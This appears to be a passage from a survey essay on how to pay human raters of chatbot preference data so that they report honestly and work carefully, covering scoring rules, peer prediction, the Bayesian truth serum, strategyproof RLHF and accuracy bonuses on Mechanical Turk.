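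In *Belief elicitation* (2015), Trautmann and van de Kuilen had people predict what would happen in a two-player game. Unpaid reports were as accurate as reports under five paid methods, but the paid reports better predicted people's own moves.

### What a short instruction asks raters to trust

The simplest response to Danz and colleagues' results is to tell raters that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize, without giving the figures. This worked better than full information in the experiment, but raters have to believe that the statement is true and that the vendor will apply the rule as promised. Few people check the payment rule. Only one of the 60 participants in the statement-only group asked for its details, and only two of Crosetto and colleagues' 379 participants asked to see the formula.

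The statement also has to be true of everything the rater could gain or lose, and it may not be if the vendor drops raters with low scores.

Raters who work for months may also learn from their pay. In the group that received feedback, the rate of false reports reached the full-information level within four rounds. A weekly total would reveal less than a payment listed beside every answer, but it would make it harder for raters to check that the vendor paid them correctly.

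Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the incentives, because incentives are supposed to give people a reason to be honest. Their statement-only group still had $8 at stake, and the experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether the money had any effect. Participants may have reported the number on the screen because it was the obvious thing to do.

The description without figures is a good compromise. Participants read that the computer would draw two random numbers. They would win if the urn was red and their report was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and their report was below the larger one. This is the complete binarized rule, so anyone who distrusts it can work out the payoffs. The false-report rate was 24.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 21.7% in the statement-only group. For the switching method, Healy similarly advises in *PJ's Elicitation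 Toolbox* keeping the list of payoffs off the decision screen and explaining it in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up.

### From urns to AI responses

None of these experiments asked anyone to compare AI responses. A participant who reads "8 in 10" only has to copy the number. A rater has to read two answers, perhaps look up a date, and decide how sure she is, and she may not have an exact probability in mind.

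Danz and colleagues' experiment included a harder task that is somewhat closer to rating. After reporting the known chance, participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to update their estimate. When the correct answer was clearly different from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports in the full-information group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the statement-only group. Reports therefore still shift towards the middle when people have to work out the probability themselves.

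It also appeared in beliefs about participants' own performance. The researchers repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which people add numbers and estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. Without payoff figures, men put their chance about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. This analysis had only 142 participants, but the result suggests how a payment rule could hide a real difference in confidence between two groups, such as expert and novice raters.

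If preference raters' reports moved towards 50% in a similar way, soft labels would understate the raters' confidence. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved about 29% of the way towards 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. At those rates, raters who are 80% sure would report 71% on average and those who are 70% sure would report 67%, so a ten-point difference in confidence would shrink to about four points. For the raters who are 80% sure, the score gap implied by a soft label would fall from 1.39 to 0.91.

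These figures come from students who could win $8 and saw the payoffs change as they moved a slider. Raters competing for a few cents might hedge less because the prize matters less to them, or they might ignore the payoffs. In that case, Burdea and Woon's flat-fee group may be a better guide, and the main problem would be raters who enter 50% to avoid thinking.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision and making the benefit of the right choice more obvious. Savage's three-option menu would do this if a fixed 75% chance of the prize replaced the guaranteed $75. If a rater is 95% sure of A, choosing the fixed chance lowers her chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Reporting 75% instead of 95% under the binarized rule would lower it by only 4. The incentive is still weak for a rater who is close to 75% sure, and the developer gets a coarser answer. But in Liu and colleagues'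 simulations, most of the benefit of graded labels came from adding a single middle option, so the lost precision may not matter much.

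## How can honesty be paid for when no answer is known to be right?

Every scoring rule compares a rater's report with an outcome, such as the colour of an urn or the year a canal opened. Many preference tasks have no such outcome. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her dog has died. Response A is short and plain, and response B is long and full of consoling phrases. Nobody can look up which one is better, so a developer who wants to reward honest labels can only compare raters' reports with one another.

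The simplest comparison is a bonus for agreement, which gave the fact-checker in the Suez example a reason to report B. The incentive is stronger if raters have to match a majority. Suppose a rater prefers A, the plain condolences, but, like the fact-checker, expects only 40% of raters to agree. If she earns 10 cents for matching the majority of five other raters, she earns an average of 3.2 cents by reporting A and 6.8 by reporting B. With 25 other raters, she earns 1.5 and 8.5 cents. She therefore gains more by hiding her view when the developer consults more people. If everyone who prefers A reasons this way, the dataset will show a unanimous preference for B.

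Even raters with ordinary tastes have a reason to misreport when one answer is the usual one. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who expects her peers to mark nearly every submission as acceptable. If her pay depends on agreement, she can expect to earn more by writing "acceptable" even for a submission she thinks is weak. Paying for agreement also rewards raters who don't read the responses, because they all collect the full bonus if they all click the first response every time.

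### Paying for a good prediction of one other rater

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. As Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues explain in *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2018), the method uses a proper scoring rule to reward reports that help predict another rater's report. The rater only picks A or B. The developer converts her pick into the prediction that an honest person with that preference would make about another rater's label, then scores this prediction against the label that the other rater gave.

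This works because people's own tastes tell them something about other people's. Suppose raters start out thinking that about 20% of people prefer plain condolences. A rater who finds that she likes A takes this as a hint that others might too, and raises her estimate to 40%. One who likes B lowers his to 15%. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of a dollar, the payments are:

| Report | Other rater picks A | Other rater picks B | Average if she prefers A | Average if she prefers B |
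|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64¢ | 84¢ | 76¢ | 81¢ |
| B | 28¢ | 98¢ | 70¢ | 87¢ |

A rater who prefers A now does best by reporting A, although she still expects to be in the minority. Her gain from honesty is 6 cents, the square of the gap between the two predictions (0.25² ≈ 0.06). If raters thought their own taste was unrelated to anyone else's, the gap would be zero and so would the incentive. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI tools for research in economic theory, describes a proposed scheme for honest grading that failed for this reason. The scheme scored each grader against a figure built to be independent of what that grader had seen.

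The method has two serious weaknesses. The developer must know the 40% and the 15% in advance, which is unlikely for a pair of responses that nobody has judged. Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that no rater can profitably abandon alone. If all the raters report B without reading the responses, each earns 98 cents, while honest raters average about 85. So the method protects a sincere minority view only if the other raters are already honest.

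### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need to know raters' beliefs in advance by asking for them. Each rater picks a response and then predicts what share of the other raters will pick each one. The prediction earns more the closer it is to the actual shares. The pick earns more if it turns out to be "surprisingly common", and its score is

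ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is geometric. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the respondents choose when the prediction was 25%. The same answer would be surprisingly uncommon if the prediction had been 75%.

Suppose that 30% of a large group prefers A in the condolence example. These raters predicted that 40% would pick A, and the rest predicted 15%, so the average prediction is about 20%. Everyone who picked A scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.40. The average prediction for B was 77%, but only 70% picked it, so those raters score −0.09. The minority earns more because its view is more common than the average prediction.

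This won't always happen. If only 10% had picked A, the raters who picked it would have scored −0.50. But an honest rater who prefers A expects it to be more common than predicted. She thinks 40% will pick A, and she knows that raters who prefer B will predict less than that, so she expects the average prediction to be below 40%. A rater who prefers B can make the same argument about B.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates what Prelec proved, which is that honesty is an equilibrium and that the average score for picks is higher when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium. For example, if everyone picks B and predicts that everyone will, they all score ln(1), which is zero. The proof requires a large group whose members are interchangeable, start with the same beliefs, and hold views that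 are independent of each other once the true state of opinion is fixed.

Preference datasets rarely have many raters for each pair. NVIDIA, for example, collected three to five labels. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Witkowski and Parkes found a case with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy. They also designed a version of the method for small groups. The incentive weakens when everybody already knows how opinion is divided, because no answer can then be surprisingly common.

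Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic to assume shared starting beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) finds it applicable in many practical settings, but objects to a stronger assumption, that people who make the same observation end up with identical beliefs about everyone else. In the condolence example, the stronger assumption would mean that every rater who prefers A expects exactly 40% to agree, but a rater who grew up in a family of plain speakers might expect 60%.

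There is little evidence of how well the truth serum works when people report their preferences. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a literature review, found very few uses of it in surveys where people choose between products. In one study the review covers, the truth serum removed the bias in hypothetical answers for only one of the goods tested.

The method also limits what a rater can report about herself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that her first answer must be a category, not a probability. A developer could offer "A much better" and "A slightly better" as categories, but would then need the rater to make a prediction for each. Her second answer is already graded, since it estimates a population share that the developer can check.

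### A bonus and a penalty from three comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for the kind of label that developers already collect. Each rater judges a single pair and predicts nothing. To pay a rater who compared A with B, the developer needs a third response, C, and two other raters:

1. The paid rater compares A with B.
2. A second rater compares C with B.
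3. A third rater compares C with A.

If the paid rater picks A, she gets a bonus when C beats B and a penalty when C beats A. If she picks B, she gets a bonus when B beats C and a penalty when A beats C. Suppose the bonus and penalty are 2 cents each:

| Other two raters' picks | Pay for picking A | Pay for picking B |
|---|---|---|
| C over B, and A over C | +2¢ | −2¢ |
| C over B, and C over A | 0 | 0 |
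| B over C, and A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C, and C over A | −2¢ | +2¢ |

The paid rater loses money only when the three picks form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Adding 2 cents to every payment would avoid fines without changing the incentive.

A rater who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. Suppose all rankings of the three responses are equally likely at first, and raters pick the better of two neighbouring responses 80% of the time and the best over the worst 90% of the time. After preferring A to B, she should give C a 60% chance of beating B and a 40% chance of beating A. Under this payment, reporting A then earns her 0.4 cents on average, while reporting B costs her 0.4 cents.

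The penalty removes the reward for not reading. If everyone clicks the first response or clicks at random, the bonus and penalty cancel out on average and everyone earns zero.

The proof assumes *strong stochastic transitivity*. If most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those. The Bradley-Terry model always has this property. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 78% of the time. A developer who trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model already makes this assumption.

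Weaker consistency isn't enough to ensure that honesty is rewarded. In one of Chen and colleagues' counterexamples, raters pick the better of two responses ranked next to each other 90% of the time, but pick the best over the worst only 60% of the time. An honest rater should then expect more penalties than bonuses. Something like this could happen if very different responses are harder to compare than similar ones.

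The theory also assumes that no response is the favourite before anyone reads it, and that it doesn't matter which rater judges which pair. Under these conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium. Among equilibria in which every rater uses the same strategy, it pays the most, tied only with the one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think. They also prove that no essentially different payment based on the three picks would make an honest report the best one in every situation of this type. The main drawback for the developer is that each pair needs a third response that raters have compared with both members, which can make the set of comparisons up to six times as large.

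To test the payment, Chen and colleagues used a Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women of similar age and background, turned their rankings into pairwise picks, and calculated each woman's average earnings over 100 draws. With the real rankings, 76.3% of the women had positive average earnings, compared with about half when random picks replaced everyone's answers. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5% had positive average earnings with their real rankings. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the sets of three sushi in the selected group, so the payment appears to work despite some violations of that assumption.

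Nobody received these payments, so the test shows that the formula favours real rankings over random ones, but not that people would respond to it. The payment for picking B is always the negative of the payment for picking A, so each of the other 23.7% of the women would have earned more by reversing every answer. Some were probably unlucky in the draws, but others may have unusual tastes.

Chen and colleagues accept that the method can fail when opinion is polarized. Their example is phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want something cheap and stable. If two buyers who want a cheap, stable phone determine the pay of one who wants the newest technology, she may earn more by misreporting. The method can therefore protect a rater who happens to have an unusual opinion of one response, but not one who knows that her tastes generally differ from other people's.

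### Agreement on the order of several responses

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* shows that rewarding plain agreement can work if raters rank several responses. A rater gains a point for every pair that she and another rater put in the same order and loses a point for every pair they put in opposite orders. Four responses make six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is 4.

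Paying for agreement fails when an evaluator knows before reading that the usual answer is "acceptable" and so expects her peers to write it. With rankings, she has no reason to expect A to be placed above B before she reads them. If she then prefers A, another careful reader is more likely than not to prefer it too. For each pair, her honest order is therefore her best guess of her peers' order.

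For this to hold, all raters must be trying to perceive the same underlying order, though some can be more accurate than others. Each rater must also be more likely to see any two responses in their true order than in the reverse, whatever she thinks of the remaining responses. Standard ranking models meet this condition. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the condition fails, sometimes no fixed payment of this general type makes an honest report the rater's best choice.

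Their main result is that, if the other raters are honest, an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other ranking would. This is stronger than a guarantee about average pay, because she should be honest even if she dislikes risk or needs a minimum score to keep her job. Under the quadratic rule, a minimum score could make her hedge or exaggerate. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, had found that no existing peer prediction method offered this stronger guarantee without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for yes-or-no answers.

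Raters could still get the maximum score by all submitting the same fixed ranking. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, so that "the first response" means something different to each of them. They prove that if raters base their rankings only on their judgement of quality, honesty then pays the most, though it again ties with everybody reversing their rankings.

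In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest rankings scored better at every level, as the theory predicts. On the sushi data, the researchers compared real rankings with random, partly shuffled, fixed and reversed ones. The real rankings generally scored best, but not at every level, so a person facing a particular cut-off might sometimes gain by misreporting. Average scores fell steadily as the researchers swapped more neighbouring items in one person's ranking, which is useful for a developer who wants pay to reflect the quality of the work. As in the earlier test, the rankings came from people who were not competing for these scores.

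Like a plain choice between A and B, a ranking contains no information about preference strength.

### Raters who want to change the model

All these methods assume that raters care only about their pay. A rater who also cares how the chatbot will behave has another reason to misreport. Some developers might want raters who represent a community to influence the chatbot, but exaggeration would give some members of that community more influence than others.

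*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a rater who reports probabilities can gain by misreporting them. Suppose one rater believes response A is better with 60% probability, and everyone else gives it 20%. The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gave to each response, then rescales these so that they add up to 100%. If the rater is honest, the lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, and the result is 33% for A. If she reports 87% for A, the lowest figure for B falls to 13% and the result for A rises to about 60%, which is what she wanted. This combination rule is unusually easy to manipulate. With a simple average and ten raters, she could raise the result only from 24% to 28%.

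One method charges each rater for the harm her report does to the others. The developer chooses the result that minimizes the total distance from everyone's reports. Each rater then pays the difference between the others' total distance from this result and what that total would have been if the developer had left out her report. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays an amount equal to the other bidders' loss.

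Suppose there are two raters, one at 60% and one at 20%, and distance means the squared difference. The developer's best compromise is the average of the two reports. The first rater's options are:

| Her report | Result | Her own dissatisfaction | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% (honest) | 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 60% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

An honest report has the lowest total, and Park and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the other raters report. But adding the two columns requires the developer to know how much money a given amount of dissatisfaction is worth to the rater. If the rater cares three times as much about the result as the developer assumed when setting the charge, her best report is 80%. The raters who feel most strongly about the model are therefore the most likely to exaggerate.

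Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF projects do not charge raters. They suggest that a government could charge them through taxes, or that a large developer could adjust individual payments. In their experiments, they train personalized reward models on summaries of Reddit posts but do not test the charges.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments impractical and look for a training method that raters cannot manipulate. To make one of their examples concrete, suppose that raters judge accuracy and warmth. Model A offers 0.5 points of each, and model B offers 0.75 points of accuracy and no warmth. One rater values only accuracy and the other only warmth. If both are honest, A is worth 1 point to them in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If the first rater instead pretends to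 dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's total appears to be 0.5 and B's is still 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The first rater then gains 0.25 points and the other loses 0.5.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group. Preventing this completely can also sacrifice much of the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a fully strategyproof method with k raters cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. If voters can never gain by lying, the voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or consider only two fixed options, and either kind of rule can ignore what most people want.

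They avoid this by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming more about the problem. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows cautiously for estimation errors. A median is hard to manipulate by exaggerating. If three raters give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 even if the third claims 50.

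The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. The trained model approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and labels both increase. But the proof requires that each rater's preferences be a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can change one feature without affecting the others. A chatbot that becomes less accurate as it becomes warmer would violate the second condition. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real raters and language models.

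### Shortcuts, shared mistakes and confusing rules

Shuffling responses doesn't stop raters from coordinating on something they can all see. Chen and colleagues give the example of evaluators who rank work by its authors' institutions instead of its quality. Similarly, chatbot raters could all prefer the longer response, without needing to communicate. Under the ranking method, they would agree perfectly. Under the bonus-penalty payment, they would average 0.67 cents in the example where honest raters average 0.4, because length is easier to judge consistently than quality. A developer could check whether labels follow length, but raters who sincerely prefer longer answers would produce the same pattern.

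Charges for influence are also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose two raters' true positions are 60%, a third's is 20%, and distance is again the squared difference. If the first two both report 80%, the result rises from 47% to 60%. Each one's dissatisfaction plus charge falls from 0.027 to 0.020, because part of the charge depends on the partner's exaggerated report.

Honest raters can also share a mistake, and the bonus-penalty payment can then give a rater who notices it a reason to hide what she knows. Suppose the fact-checker in the Suez example prefers A because its date is correct, but expects other raters to miss the error in B. A third history, C, has the right date but is as dull as A. She expects C to beat B 40% of the time and to beat A 50% of the time. Reporting A would then cost her 0.2 cents on average, while reporting B would earn her 0.2 cents.

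Finally, raters may not understand why honesty should pay. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), which uses the truth serum in its survey, notes that researchers often promise bonuses for truthful answers without showing participants the mathematics. This may be wise, since Danz and colleagues' participants became less honest when they saw the payoffs. But while honesty pays best under the binarized rule whatever other raters do, under peer prediction, the truth serum and the bonus-penalty payment it pays best only if the other raters are honest too. Under those three methods, a rater who suspects that her colleagues are clicking at random has good reason to doubt the promise.

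## Do accuracy bonuses make raters work harder?

An honest report can still be useless if the rater put too little effort into it. Suppose she skims the two Suez responses for five seconds, misses the dates, and reports a 50% chance that A is better. She does believe that, but the developer wanted her to look up the year first. Most of the evidence on whether a bonus can get workers to put in that extra effort comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers can randomly assign workers to different pay and count their mistakes.

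### Paying more and paying for accuracy

In 2009, Mason and Watts paid workers a fixed sum per task and varied the sum. According to *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, the workers put images in order or found words in a jumble of letters, and could decide how many tasks to do. Those on higher pay did more tasks, but their work was no better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising because someone on a fixed fee earns most by doing work that is just good enough and starting the next task. In a survey after the Mason and Watts tasks, workers at every pay level tended to name a fair price above what they had received.

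A bonus for accuracy can improve workers' performance. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues added 20 typos to articles of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find them. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't. In a second experiment with new workers, the gain was 1.2 typos. Both results were barely statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

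A third group received the extra dollar whatever they found, and they also found 1.3 more typos. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that no payment on Mechanical Turk is truly fixed. A client can reject poor work, which costs the worker the fee and lowers their approval rating, so a larger fee gives them more to lose. The researchers describe a worker as choosing the level of effort that maximizes

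base pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of earning it − cost of the effort

where both chances are the worker's own guesses. To test this, they told half the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the base pay. The guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those who received the dollar automatically. It made no clear difference to workers with an accuracy bonus, who already had a target to aim for. Van-Gael, Graepel and colleagues found something similar with a standard IQ test, on which workers did better when wrong answers could damage their reputation.

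So the threat of rejection can work like an unannounced bonus, but it is expensive if the developer has to raise everyone's pay. The automatic dollar brought the cost to $1.50 per worker. With the accuracy bonus, the improvement was about the same but the cost was 97 cents per worker, because many missed the target and didn't earn the bonus.

### How high a target and how large a bonus

Ho and colleagues then varied the target. A bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found worked about as well as one for finding 75%, though the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A 100% target produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought they couldn't meet it and gave up.

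Of the bonus targets, finding five typos produced the worst results. Five is a quarter of 20, so this was at least as demanding as the 25% target. Yet workers with the five-typo target found 1.9 fewer typos than those with the 25% target and about 0.8 fewer than those with no bonus. The workers didn't know how many typos there were, so those with the percentage target may have assumed they needed more than five. Telling raters exactly how many gold questions they must pass could discourage effort in the same way.

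The bonus also has to be large enough to notice. With the target at 75%, a 5-cent bonus did not improve quality. Bonuses of 50 cents and a dollar did, but the second 50 cents added less than the first.

This may explain why Yin and colleagues found no effect of bonus size. Their workers either clicked a moving button as often as possible for three minutes or looked for five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. Workers offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4. Even the 4-cent bonus was four times the base pay, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they were willing to. Yin and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no group without a bonus.

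The researchers did find that changing the bonus mattered. Every worker did two tasks of the same kind. On the picture task, workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.3 differences more than workers who stayed at 4 cents, and their time on the task rose by 95 seconds more. When the bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents, workers' scores dropped by 0.6 differences more than those of workers who stayed at 4 cents. The researchers excluded anyone who later misremembered whether the bonus had changed, so these results describe people who noticed whether it had. The results suggest that workers judge a bonus against the previous one, and that a project that starts with generous bonuses and then cuts them could end up with worse work than one that paid little from the start.

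Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial and social incentives in 2011 and found that most made little difference. Four of them raised or cut pay depending on whether a worker's answers matched the correct answers or other workers' answers. Of these four, only the penalty for disagreeing with other workers clearly changed the quality of the work. Yin and colleagues report that, among all 14, two schemes that tied pay to other workers' answers improved quality. Ho and colleagues consider the bonuses, which were 3 cents on a base of 30, too small to work. Paying for agreement can encourage care when a question has a right answer, since careful workers tend to converge on it, but on a question of taste it gives raters a reason to hide minority views.

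### Tasks where trying harder helps

Even a large bonus can fail if extra effort doesn't improve the answer. Ho and colleagues offered a dollar for accuracy on four tasks. Besides proofreading, workers judged whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical, copied out handwritten text, or transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. The researchers used time spent as a rough measure of effort:

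| Task | Did slower workers do better without a bonus? | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing pictures | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | Better than any other pay scheme |
| Copying handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing speech | No | No effect at any of three targets |

Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. On the recordings, accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but workers seem to have reached the limit of what they could hear.

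Four tasks are too few to prove that this is why the bonuses worked or failed, and slower workers may simply be more careful people. But the pattern is consistent with a review of 74 laboratory studies by Camerer and Hogarth, who found that performance pay helps on tasks such as memorizing and clerical work, where trying harder improves the result.

Rating chatbot answers involves all of these cases. A bonus might persuade a rater to look up when the Suez Canal opened, which takes effort but no special knowledge. It can't help a rater without medical training recognize a dangerous drug interaction from memory, just as it didn't help workers hear an unfamiliar accent. A rater comparing the two replies to the user whose dog has died may know which one she prefers after one careful reading. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot on fixed pay to check whether slower workers do better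 before offering bonuses. For preference labels, the pilot would need some pairs with trusted answers.

### A rater who either reads or tosses a coin

A preference rater's effort is harder to check than a proofreader's. Anyone who knows where the typos are can count how many a proofreader found, but a developer who sees a surprising preference label can't tell whether the rater was careless or has unusual taste. Developers also can't judge a rater's effort from improvements in the trained model, because they mix each rater's labels with thousands of others.

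Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem with a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer pays for effort it can't observe. In the model, a rater reads a share *e* of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. When she reads carefully, she chooses as a random member of the population would, so if 70% of people prefer A, she picks A 70% of the time. The developer wants to estimate *e*.

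The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. The expected rate of agreement is

(1 + c × e) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. For a single pair, c = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p is the chance that a careful rater picks A and q is the chance that the expert does. The developer then averages c over all the pairs.

The alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the developer shows the rater some pairs twice and counts how often she gives the same answer. The same formula applies, but c now depends only on how reliably a careful rater repeats herself. If she does so 95% of the time, c is 0.9. The table compares a rater who reads everything with one who tosses a coin every time:

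| Check | c | Agreement, careful rater | Agreement, coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 95% of people prefer A | 0.81 | 90.5% | 50% |
| Expert, 80% prefer A | 0.36 | 68% | 50% |
| Expert, 60% prefer A | 0.04 | 52% | 50% |
| Rater's own earlier answer | 0.90 | 95% | 50% |

(In the expert rows, the expert is as likely as anyone else to prefer A.)

When opinion is split 60:40, a careful rater and a coin-tosser agree with the expert almost equally often. Telling them apart would take more than 80 times as many checks as it would with an 80:20 split. The coin-tosser can even agree with the expert more often. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer the plain condolences and the expert has an 80% chance of preferring the long ones. Careful raters then agree with the expert only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-tossers, so a bonus for agreement would pay coin-tossers more.

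Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an ideal expert would have to inspect to reliably identify a less careful rater, assuming the expert knew exactly how opinion was divided on every pair. In three of four preference datasets, it took between 100 and 500 labels. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer assesses them weekly, experts would have to inspect 10% to 50% of all labels, which leaves less reason to hire separate raters. The fourth dataset required far fewer inspections because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

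Self-consistency checks need no expert and don't penalize unusual tastes, but their advantage depends on how often careful raters give the same answer twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume 99% when they calculate the value of different contracts. The ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who judged pairs again after three days chose the same response only 68% of the time. If they had read every pair carefully, c would be 0.36, no better than an expert check on pairs with an 80:20 split. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the general pattern holds under other assumptions about repeatability, but a developer would need to measure repeatability before relying on these checks.

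The model also assumes that careless raters answer at random, but many don't. A rater who always picks the longer response will agree with herself every time, even if the developer swaps the order of the responses on the second showing. A rater who remembers her earlier answers can also agree with herself every time by repeating them. If a careful rater misses the wrong canal date the first time and notices it the second time, her improvement counts against her in the check.

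### One large bonus or a little for every check

Once the developer can check raters, it has to decide how the results should affect their pay. A threshold contract pays a bonus only if the rater passes enough checks. A linear contract pays a small amount for every check she passes.

Suppose the developer repeats 20 pairs a week, and a careful rater always gives the same answer twice. The threshold contract pays $10 if at least 17 of the 20 answers match, and the linear contract pays 50 cents for each match. The table shows how much more the rater can expect to earn by reading more of the pairs carefully:

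| Share of pairs read carefully | Extra pay, threshold | Extra pay, linear |
|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 20% | $0.15 | $1.00 |
| From 20% to 40% | $0.91 | $1.00 |
| From 40% to 60% | $3.04 | $1.00 |
| From 60% to 80% | $4.56 | $1.00 |
| From 80% to 100% | $1.33 | $1.00 |

The threshold contract gives a strong incentive to raters near the cut-off and almost none to those far below it. A careless rater would have to improve a lot before earning any bonus. The linear contract rewards every improvement equally, but it also pays $5 a week to a rater who tosses a coin, so the developer would have to lower base pay to compensate. If raters report probabilities and the developer scores them with a proper rule, adding a threshold would also tempt them again to hedge or exaggerate.

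Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both contracts with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how carefully each rater works. As the number of checked pairs, n, increases, the developer's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best threshold contract and 1/n under the best linear contract. At these rates, going from 25 to 100 checks cuts the loss to about 42% of its earlier size under a threshold contract and 25% under a linear one. The researchers also prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These results describe how the loss falls when there are many checks, so they don't establish which contract is better with only ten.

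The difference comes from luck. A rater who wants the $10 will work only hard enough to aim slightly above the cut-off. As the developer adds checks, her results become more predictable and she can aim closer to the cut-off, so bad luck still makes her miss the whole bonus now and then. If she is risk-averse, the developer has to pay her more to accept that risk. Under a linear contract, an unlucky week costs her only a dollar or two. Earlier research had found that thresholds work extremely well if raters can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, because they then can't reduce their effort to just what the cut-off requires.

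Better checks help under both contracts, but more under the linear one. If a rater reads 90% of pairs carefully, one repeated pair with c = 0.9 provides as much information about her effort as 16 expert checks with c = 0.36.

All of this depends on raters disliking risk. For a rater who cares only about her average pay, a single check with a large enough reward would work as well as a hundred. The model also assumes that the developer knows how much raters dislike effort and risk, which it would have to estimate. In a companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that a threshold gives the developer more control over raters' effort than a linear contract does. The developer can set the cut-off where it wants their effort to be and expect them to end up close to it.

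### What makes a good gold question

The companion paper replaces repeated pairs with gold questions and proposes two requirements for them. Almost all attentive people should give the same answer, since otherwise a wrong answer might reflect a difference of taste. The questions should also look like the rest of the work. If raters can spot the gold questions, they can concentrate on those and rush through everything else.

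Liu, Cai and colleagues find candidates with an existing reward model. They calculate how sure the model is about each pair, keep the pairs with the highest certainty, and suggest that human experts then check them. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs about which it was most certain. (One of the six takes its labels from GPT-4, so that result doesn't show agreement with people.)

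This selects pairs that have a clear answer but also tend to be easy. If one response helps the user commit a crime and the other refuses, a rater can choose between them at a glance. The Suez pair, with its swapped digits, might never be selected, because a reward model that doesn't check dates has no basis for high confidence about it. A bonus that depends on easy gold questions can pay raters to read but not to look anything up. A developer who wants fact-checking would have to write some gold questions that require it.

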